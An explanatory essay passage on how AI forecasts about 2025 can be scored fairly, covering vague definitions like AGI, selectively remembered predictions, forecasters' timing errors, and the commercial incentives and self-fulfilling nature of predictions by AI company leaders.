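Vague terms make predictions even harder to score. Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* complains that billionaires had redefined "superintelligence" to mean smart glasses. Precise definitions can also be strange. Victor Taelin, a programmer, offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025, by which he meant a program that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as well as he could. *2025 in AI predictions* scored that prediction as false. Other companies have probably built such a program since, but few people would call it AGI.

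People also remember some predictions much better than others. At the March 2025 event where he made the 90% prediction about code, Amodei also said that Anthropic's models might reach the company's next risk level that year, at which a model could give an unskilled person serious help with a biological weapon. That forecast is far less famous, but it was about right. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced the safeguards for that level with Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached it.

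Systematic scoring partly avoids this problem because forecasters commit to their answers in advance. In December 2024, a writer for the blog Planned Obsolescence registered answers to a survey about what AI would do in 2025. The writer was somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores and much too pessimistic about AI companies' revenue. So a forecaster who predicts AGI too early has not necessarily overestimated everything else about AI.

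A forecaster can also be right about what AI will be able to do but wrong about when. Aidan McLau, another forecaster in *2025 in AI predictions*, gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, but a later OpenAI model solved one in September 2026. Someone who had dismissed the idea would have scored better on the 2025 question despite understanding less about where AI was going.

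Leaders have commercial reasons to promise fast progress, since such promises attract investors, customers and staff. Redwood Research points out that Amodei benefits if people think his predictions came true. Sounding careful can also help their business, because it reassures regulators and companies that want a dependable supplier. Anthropic has both motives, because it sells AI while asking governments to trust its warnings. Critics have incentives too. Marcus's newsletter would lose much of its purpose if he became convinced that AGI was close. Musk told the World Economic Forum that for quality of life it is better to be "an optimist and wrong rather than a pessimist and right", which is a bad way to make forecasts.

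The leaders can also influence what they are predicting. Altman called the intern and the automated researcher the "core thrust of our research program", so his prediction was partly a plan, and OpenAI could decide when to announce success. Anthropic can raise Claude's share of its code by encouraging staff to use Claude wherever possible. A correct prediction of this kind is weaker evidence of foresight than a correct forecast about a competitor. Such predictions can still fail, as Isomorphic Labs' trials show.

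Redwood Research wants company leaders to make more predictions for the next three to twelve months, with clear criteria, and promises to praise those who do. It would also help if leaders gave probabilities. In March 2025, Amodei said he was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident that within about two to four years models would match Nobel laureates in many fields and do any work a person can do remotely. That forecast runs until March 2029. One outcome cannot show whether 70 or 80 percent was the right number. Twenty forecasts made with that confidence would be a better test, because about fifteen should come true.
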